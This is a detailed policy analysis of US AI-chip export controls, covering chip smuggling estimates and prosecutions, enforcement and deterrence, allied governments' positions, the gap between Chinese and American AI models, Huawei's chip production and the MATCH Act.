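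The other objection concerns security. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors, which are hidden ways to bypass a device's normal protections. The regulator pointed to American proposals to track exported chips. Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star.

Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The company argued that hackers could exploit any backdoor. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December, it repeated the denial and added that its chips had no tracking hardware. The product is consistent with that last claim, since it runs as software on the server.

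Supporters of location checks can answer that signing a random number does not give anyone access to a customer's data or a way to turn off the chip. The feature does not have to be secret either. Converge Digest reports that Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install for Fleet Intelligence, so customers can see what it collects. This answers most of the complaint about back doors, but usage readings still go to an American company, and new firmware can contain mistakes that attackers exploit. The complaint about kill switches is much stronger against the 5G design, which would stop a chip that failed its checks.

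Tracking could make Huawei's chips more attractive to buyers who distrust the American government. In China this may make little difference to sales, because the Chinese government already limits purchases of Nvidia's chips. Buyers in South-East Asia have more choice, but they may accept tracking if it helps them get American licences. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, who complained that honest customers now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if promising to use it helped those customers win approval.

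## Detecting and punishing diversion

Few exported chips can report their own location yet, so estimates of diversion rely on court papers, press investigations, online advertisements and customs records. These estimates range from a few hundred chips to more than a million, largely because researchers counted different things.

### What each estimate counts

C4ADS, an American nonprofit, identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips on regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 540 H100s at $25,000 each, and it includes only shipments C4ADS could trace. The count is good evidence that diversion happens but a poor measure of its scale, because customs records seldom name the chips inside a server. C4ADS also cites $4.6 billion of purchases by Megaspeed, but that figure covers everything the company bought.

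The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS warns that these figures are patchy and probably unreliable. A broker can advertise chips it does not have, and two brokers can advertise the same chips.

CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024 by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. It got 140,000, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Most of the uncertainty is in the sales per seller, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Reporters' counts of sellers vary less, with more than 70 in the Wall Street Journal and nearly 100 in the New York Times.

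The Financial Times estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. It based the estimate on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Multiplying that figure by four would probably overstate the total for a normal year, because the H20 restriction had just pushed buyers towards the black market.

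Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations. One starts from a list of alleged cases, discounts for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scales up for undetected cases. This gives about 530,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025. The other counts sellers, as CNAS did, and gives about 700,000. Epoch combines the two to get the 660,000 mentioned earlier.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Estimate | 90% range |
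|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 2022–2025 | Traced shipments | About 540 H100s' worth | – |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | Reported sales | 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, as Epoch converts them | – |
| CNAS | 2024 | Sellers times assumed sales | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | CNAS's estimate, extended by a year | 378,000 chips, or 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million H100e |
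| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Alleged cases and sellers, both scaled up | 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million H100e |

Epoch's total is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference is because Epoch counts more chips, and the rest is because it assumes that more of them are powerful Blackwell models. The rows also overlap, so adding the estimates together would count some chips twice. Some of the chips that the Financial Times reported, for example, may also appear in the Super Micro indictment.

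### How much of this is documented

Epoch's list of alleged cases totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of it. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000. That figure covers all $2.5 billion of servers that an intermediary bought. Prosecutors say most of those servers went to China, but they give a specific figure only for $510 million worth. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, based on the gap between the 136,000 chips it imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia has since said it counted every chip.

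A stricter count leaves out Megaspeed and includes only the $510 million from the Super Micro case:

282,000 − 111,000 − 141,000 × (1 − 510 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 59,000 H100e

Even this consists largely of allegations. Epoch's median is 11 times as high, and most of the difference depends on how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch assumes that about 25% is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. One argument for a fairly high rate is that catching a repeat offender usually reveals earlier shipments too.

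Epoch's two calculations agree, which is only mildly reassuring because their ranges are so wide that they would have overlapped anyway. Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Super Micro case.

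Such a gap can have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. A Malaysian-made server sold lawfully through Singapore could therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Still, the gap is large and fits the other evidence. A total of several hundred thousand H100e by the end of 2025 seems likely, though Epoch's median could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

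### The main prosecutions

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five of them. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, and in one case a judge excluded key evidence. The table shows the three largest American cases and one from Taiwan.

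| Case | Dates of alleged shipments | Alleged value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024–May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Owner and company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Super Micro staff and contractor, New York | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | Charges in March 2026; one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one at large |
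| Nine people, Taiwan | Not before 2025 | 74 servers, about $40 million | Charges in August 2026 |
| Owner of Earthmade Computer, California | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million | Arrest in October 2026 |

In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawfully exporting H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, which gave investigators payment records to follow. The pleas came only five months after the last shipments.

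The $160 million overstates what China received. Epoch counts only the 1,776 H100s that the plea deal indicates reached China, worth about $44 million at $25,000 each. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu agreed to cooperate with authorities, which could reduce his sentence and help prosecutors find other suppliers. A judge was due to sentence him in February 2026.

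Prosecutors filed an indictment against three people linked to Super Micro on 17 March 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president; Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a South-East Asian company to order $2.5 billion of servers, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

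Prosecutors say the $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At Epoch's prices, that would be about 29,000 H100e, nearly enough for the four-month training run in the first section. The timing may reflect a rush to ship before 15 May, when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule.

There were earlier chances to notice the alleged scheme. The intermediary had become one of Super Micro's largest customers in 2024, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*. In August 2025, three months after the alleged shipments, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection, but prosecutors say these were non-working copies. In December, surveillance cameras recorded someone preparing to deceive a BIS inspector too. The charges came three months later, almost two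 and a half years after the scheme allegedly began.

Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Fortune (2026) reports that the court postponed his trial because his lawyer argued that documents a grand jury had demanded from Super Micro might help the defence. He is due in court in May 2027.

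Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its own rules. It has dismissed several employees. The Securities and Exchange Commission has demanded documents about the company's customers.

The US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Greg Lui on 1 October 2026 in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork to send servers through Malaysia and Singapore to buyers in China, including the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. He is charged with conspiracy to break the export rules, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No court has tested the charges. The arrest came at least about two years after the alleged shipments.

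Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators in such cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they are less likely to run out of time than the Japanese prosecutors in the Toshiba case. But a buyer that obtained H100s in 2023 has had three years' use from them, and an American court has no practical way to recover them. Selling the chips is not a crime in China, and Chinese universities and research institutes have even listed purchases of restricted chips in public records. Prosecution therefore helps mainly by deterring future shipments.

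### Do the penalties deter?

Conspiracy to break the 2018 export act carries up to 20 years in prison. Smuggling carries up to 10 years, and the related conspiracy counts in the Super Micro case carry up to five each. BIS does not need a criminal trial to bar a company from receiving American exports or to impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

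On average, diversion pays if

gain > chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose a reseller buys chips for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million. It gains $50 million before costs, and the maximum civil penalty is $200 million. If the chance of punishment is 25%, the share of diversion that Epoch thinks comes to light, the expected penalty is

0.25 × $200 million = $50 million

and the reseller breaks even. Epoch suggests that black-market prices may be up to twice the manufacturer's price, in which case the reseller would come out ahead. The table shows how high the chance of punishment would have to be to deter different sellers, with an assumed profit margin for the manufacturer.

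| Seller of chips that cost or sell for $100 million | Gain | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with a 10% margin | $10 million | 5% |
| Reseller charging 1.5 times the normal price | $50 million | 25% |
| Reseller charging twice the normal price | $100 million | 50% |

Fines should therefore work much better against manufacturers than against resellers. A manufacturer earns only its usual margin on a diverted server and has a business to lose, while a reseller can earn the whole black-market mark-up and may have few assets left when BIS finds it. The 25% chance of detection also overstates the chance of punishment, because it includes cases that only journalists found. If half of the detected cases led to the full penalty, the chance of punishment would be 12.5%, and only the manufacturer in the table would lose money on average.

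Prison matters more to the people who run small resellers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Suppose a broker stands to make $5 million personally and has a 25% chance of a one-year sentence. The expected sentence is three months, which would deter only someone who valued a year of freedom at more than $20 million. The same chance of the 20-year maximum would deter anyone who valued a year at more than $1 million. Sentences usually rise with the sums involved, so the large cases now in court will be a better test of deterrence than this one.

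Raising the maximum sentence further would probably achieve little. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to their chances of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. Those chances depend on how well BIS can investigate.

### BIS's money, officers and data

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, which paid for licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. The request for fiscal 2027 is $450 million, more than twice as much, though Congress decides how much of it BIS gets. Even the full request is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025.

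In recent years BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, each usually responsible for several countries. They check buyers of many kinds of goods, not just chips. Adding officers would cost little compared with the value of the trade. If each cost $500,000 a year, including housing and travel, 20 more would cost $10 million, or about 4% of the requested increase.

Better data might help even more. Avellar and Grunewald blame BIS's difficulties largely on its small budget and outdated technology. Exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States, but it is unclear how systematically BIS compares these filings with its other records. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online system where companies would upload their documents and language models would check for mismatches.

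Such a system could have flagged a new intermediary whose orders suddenly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. It would miss much of the trade if it relied only on American filings, because a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia does not need one. BIS would have to get records of such shipments from manufacturers or other governments.

### Paying people to report violations

Warehouse staff, freight clerks and salespeople may see a diversion long before BIS does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay them to report it. An informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10–30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a $36 million penalty like Bosch's, the award would be between $3.6 million and $10.8 million.

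The bill would give BIS 120 days to open a secure site for reports. BIS would have to begin investigating within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers would be forbidden to dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report violations. Informants' rewards would come from a fund financed by export-control fines, so they would need little new public money.

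By the calculation above, raising the chance of punishment from 25% to 35% would add $20 million to the expected penalty on a $100 million shipment. The reward gives the strongest incentive to informants inside large companies, because those companies can pay large fines. An employee of a shell company with an empty bank account might get nothing, even though shell companies are the hardest for BIS to find. The 60-day deadline could also overwhelm BIS if the rewards attracted thousands of reports and Congress did not fund more investigators.

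The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. It is not among the three chip bills due to go into the defence bill.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

The governments that BIS relies on for visits, records and arrests have interests that differ from Washington's, and from one another's.

Singapore says it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. But lying to a supplier is a crime under its own law, and in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Epoch lists the equipment's value as about $390 million. By prosecuting fraud, Singapore protects its reputation as a reliable place to do business without openly siding with Washington against China, its largest trading partner. The drawback for Washington is that a buyer who tells the supplier the truth may break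 American law without committing fraud in Singapore.

Malaysia has more to gain from data centres and more to lose if the chips stop coming. Its export permits and planned disclosure rules should help it argue for easier licensing, but enforcing them may drive away some Chinese customers and shipping business. A landlord that drops a suspect tenant can lose less money than expected, because other customers may want the capacity. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre ended the company's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts, enough to power about 49,000 H100s, to another cloud provider.

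Both countries now need American licences for most advanced chips. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. This reduces the immediate risk of diversion, but it also hurts honest buyers and gives their governments less reason to cooperate. Washington could more reasonably ask for their help if it approved licences faster for countries that investigate and prosecute smugglers.

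Taiwan has the strongest reasons to help. China threatens it militarily, and its chip and server industries depend on American designs and customers. In 2025 it added Huawei to its own export-control list. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in the port of Keelung charged nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. With eight chips each, they would provide only about 1,400 H100e, a tiny share of any estimate of total diversion. But the case, if proved, would contradict Jensen Huang's earlier insistence that such servers were too big to smuggle.

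Taiwanese authorities, with Super Micro's help, have also seized 50 servers that buyers had obtained by deceiving an authorised reseller. They detained four of the company's workers for questioning. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Super Micro denied that investigators had raided its offices and said it had given them access to employees' workstations and devices. These investigations disrupt companies that Taiwan relies on for exports.

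Taiwan's help also matters in the New York case, because American prosecutors say Steven Chang lives in Taiwan. The United States has no extradition treaty with it, so unless he travels abroad or Taiwan agrees to hand him over, only a Taiwanese court is likely to try him.

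## What the controls have done to capability, Chinese chipmaking and sales

BIS wanted the controls to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, and so keep their models behind American ones. Analysts have to infer the controls' effect from the gap between the two countries' models, the number of chips Huawei makes and Nvidia's accounts, because they can't observe what would have happened if China had been free to buy any chip.

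### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, every leading model on the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The lag for any one model is less certain. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, close to the score of an OpenAI model released seven and a half months earlier. Its margin of error runs from 141.0 to 147.2, so it could have been about 5 to 10 months behind.

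The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then used a method from exam marking, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

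DeepSeek V4 matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 has an even chance.

DeepSeek's own results put the model only about two months behind, mostly because DeepSeek chose different tests. On public mathematics tests, V4 scored 96–97%, about as well as the American models. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public questions can leak into training text, so unpublished tests are better evidence. CAISI also committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the least flattering ones afterwards. However, it belongs to the same department as BIS, which has an interest in showing that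 the controls work.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for a newer Chinese model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a similar estimate the same month, based on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026).

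| Tester and subject | Chinese model | Similar American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several | 4–7 months |

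The gap is wider on long cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. In a separate test of writing attack software, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. These results are preliminary and cover only a few tests.

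A gap in months also depends on how the tester defines it. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it was about eight months behind if matched with GPT-5, the weaker of the two, and five if matched with Claude Opus 4.5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's results and measure the distance between the lines. This avoids having to choose which model to match, but the result depends on which models are included. The date of the comparison also matters. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September.

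Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed". It found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). That figure appears to come from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best models there score around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56% of votes against its Chinese rival. Voters mostly ask everyday questions that both models can answer, so the votes are a poor way to detect a lead in difficult work. CAISI's unpublished tests are more useful for judging the controls, which target the most capable models.

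### Why the gap is weak evidence about the controls

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to using less computation in training than its leading rivals. Junyang Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Developers have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses weak results and attracts state help. But admitting a shortage also puts off customers and investors, and these accounts are consistent with the estimates of China's supply.

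China can be short of chips and still have models that are only slightly behind American ones. According to the Institute for Progress's figures, rented and diverted chips provide more than two-fifths of China's computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. More recently, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, those models show what Chinese developers can do with chips that the controls failed to keep from them.

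Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, also narrows the gap. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyber tasks. That is plausible because American companies block many requests for attack software, which leaves fewer answers for a distilled model to learn from. But the weakness could equally come from a lack of computing power for practising long tasks.

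Scarcity also gives Chinese developers a reason to use their chips more efficiently. They usually publish their methods, so American companies can use those methods too. As a result, Chinese models could look strong relative to their computing power while the gap with American models changes little.

A large gap would not prove that the controls had worked, either. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, and Chinese developers had nothing close to it for about a year after its release. American companies also had more money. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford counted $285.9 billion of private American investment in AI. Epoch's series starts in 2023, so it has no data from before the controls to compare with.

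The size of the effect can still be estimated roughly. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other newly restricted destinations had regularly provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. By Epoch's customs estimate, about 10% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in China. If China had instead received 20–25%, it would have had 2 to 2.5 times as much. At the combined growth rate of 15-fold a year used earlier, that is worth three to four months:

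12 × ln(2) ÷ ln(15) = 3.1

12 × ln(2.5) ÷ ln(15) = 4.1

On this estimate, the gap of about seven months would have been roughly half as long without the controls. This probably overstates the controls' effect, because the customs estimate leaves out chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. It could understate the effect if Chinese companies would have wanted more than their old share once they were free to buy.

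*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the controls or the crackdown caused it.

### How many accelerators China makes

Huawei made about 805,000 accelerators in 2025, according to an estimate in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, which would provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators, but they compete with Huawei for much of the same factory capacity.

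Chinese factories did not make all of Huawei's processors. TSMC made 2 million before discovering the deception, enough for all of Huawei's 2025 accelerators even if each used two. Huawei probably put some of them into chips sold in 2024, so the share of 2025 accelerators that contained them is unknown, but growth in 2025 overstates what Chinese factories could produce.

Huawei's chip shipments in China rose sharply in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, AI Frontiers had cited industry forecasts that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it found new imports of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei had announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use memory it designed itself, which may partly explain the increase. So far, the forecasts have been wrong about the number of chips, but slower memory could still make each chip less useful.

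Factory equipment is a more lasting constraint. China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, uses an older type that prints with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. This light's wavelength is too long to print the finest patterns in one step, so SMIC builds them up from several overlapping exposures. Each exposure takes time and can be slightly misaligned, so the factory produces fewer chips and discards more of them. Huawei's published plans include no chip that can match the H200 until the end of 2027, more than three years after Nvidia began shipping it.

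China therefore has few accelerators to spare for other countries. In 2025 David Sacks warned that China was exporting Huawei chips to the developing world along with DeepSeek's models. AI Frontiers replied that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and was unlikely to start before it could meet demand in China. A Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project with 3,000 Huawei accelerators that May, but her office withdrew the statement within a day or so. Large exports in 2026 also seem unlikely, since Chinese companies were still ordering millions of Nvidia's graphics cards and renting chips abroad. China could still supply a few showcase projects, which might be worth more to Beijing politically than using the chips at home.

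### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Phil Kerpen, the president of an American free-market group, argued in The Washington Times that the controls "practically begged Beijing to fund a domestic competitor to Nvidia". Steinfeld argues more carefully in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the controls give the Chinese government and Chinese companies a stronger motive to invest in their own technology. He also concedes that the controls seem to have significantly damaged China's chip industry.

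Beijing was funding chipmaking long before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national chip fund of about $20 billion in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan called for China to make most of its own chips within a decade. A larger second fund followed in 2019. Huawei announced its first Ascend accelerators in 2018, before BIS put it on the Entity List. The state would presumably have supported a rival to Nvidia even without the controls. A third fund, set up in 2024, was larger still at about $47 billion, but the funds were already growing before the controls.

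The controls affected demand more. Before 2022, Alibaba or ByteDance had little reason to buy a slower chip with worse software from Huawei, which also competed with them in cloud computing. Once Nvidia's supply became unreliable, Huawei had customers who would pay for its chips and report their faults. A manufacturer needs this feedback to improve, and a government grant can't easily replace it.

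The controls on manufacturing held Huawei back. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019 and would probably have made its successors if the 2020 restrictions had not stopped it. Huawei would then have had access to a far better factory than SMIC's without resorting to deception. Without any controls, Huawei might have better chips than it has now but fewer Chinese buyers, because they could get Nvidia's chips instead.

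The claim that controls help Huawei is therefore strongest against a policy that bans chip sales but lets China buy chipmaking equipment. Kerpen also argues that controls fail because China needs only one smuggled chip to reverse-engineer. This argument is poor because Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing.

### The Match Act

The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on that equipment. American toolmakers already cannot service advanced equipment in the restricted Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a factory that bought them before the controls can keep making advanced chips only as long as someone services them.

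The bill would restrict exports in two ways, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would ban exports of the more advanced DUV machines to any buyer in China. It would also name five Chinese companies in law: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. All their factories and affiliates would face a presumption of denial, covering spare parts and technical support as well as new machines. This would stop a company from buying equipment for an older factory and moving it to an advanced one, a practice that Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes as one of the sponsors' main concerns.

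Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would extend its foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. The restrictions would be in a statute, so a later president could not simply drop them.

Lawmakers have softened the bill since April. They removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine, and Eastland reports that foreign companies would now need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than being banned from servicing them. If the US government refused every application, the effect would be the same as a ban. Like the two chip bills, this bill is due to be added to the defence bill but was not law as of 4 December.

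The Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which Xinhua, China's state news agency, based on Politico's reporting. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

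They also have money at stake. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and two of its main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The bill may also be slow to affect China, because Chinese companies bought unusually many machines while they could, accounting for nearly half of ASML's system sales in parts of 2024. Those machines will stay in use, so the servicing restrictions could matter more over the next few years than the ban on new sales.

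### What the sellers lost

Nvidia's revenue from China grew for two years after the first controls because the company sold modified chips there. These figures come from its annual reports, which count Hong Kong as part of China and assign revenue by the customer's billing address. The last row covers only licensed data-centre chips.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
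| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% |

Kerpen writes that Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2022 and had lost all of it by 2025. That may be true of the period after the H20 was restricted, but not of all of 2025. Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s before the April letter, and AI Frontiers wrote in December that it was still meeting a large part of Chinese demand.

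If China still provided 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, sales there would have been worth $22–27 billion in the latest quarter. Nvidia lost less than that because most of the chips China would have bought went to other customers. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's total revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, while it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The loss will be larger if supply catches up with demand, because Nvidia would then have spare chips and no Chinese buyers. Beijing's own purchase limits would also account for some of that loss.

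Smaller suppliers did worse. Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined earlier American restrictions on Chinese companies in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. When the government restricted one of their Chinese customers, American suppliers lost an average of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion altogether. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and they did not find enough new customers to replace the lost business. The later fall in revenue suggests that investors' first reactions were right. The AI boom may have spared Nvidia a loss that an ordinary supplier would have borne.

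Industry groups also warn that lost sales will mean less research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2025 that losing the whole Chinese market would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in the first year and cut their research spending by roughly a quarter. The estimate assumes that research spending falls in line with sales. But Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion between its 2023 and 2025 financial years, while China's share of its revenue was falling. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, so a lack of money is not limiting its research. The warning is more plausible for toolmakers, which rely more on China and have fewer other customers.

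### Selling to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang and David Sacks argue that the United States should want Chinese developers to use American chips. Their best argument is that developers who rely on Nvidia's software find it hard to switch. Most write AI programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rewrite and test a lot of code to use another company's chips. If Chinese engineers cannot buy Nvidia chips, the argument goes, they will put that effort into improving Huawei's tools. China's popular open-weight models might then run best on Huawei chips, and buyers in other countries could start choosing those chips too. Selling slightly older chips to China would delay this shift and earn the United States money for its next generation of chips.

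There is good evidence that developers depend on CUDA. AI Frontiers reports that 100 of the 103 Chinese models in a 2024 count were trained on American hardware, and Singh notes that most large Chinese technology companies still rely on CUDA for training. There is also some evidence that restrictions weaken this dependence. DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips as its main system for training its V5 model in 2027.

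It is less clear what the United States gains from the dependence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has compared AI with 5G networks, where Huawei won over many countries by selling complete packages. AI Frontiers objects that Huawei's 5G equipment ties the buyer to its software, while an Nvidia chip runs a Chinese model as easily as an American one. Many American companies now use Chinese models on American chips. This benefits Nvidia, which has opposed restrictions on open-weight models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

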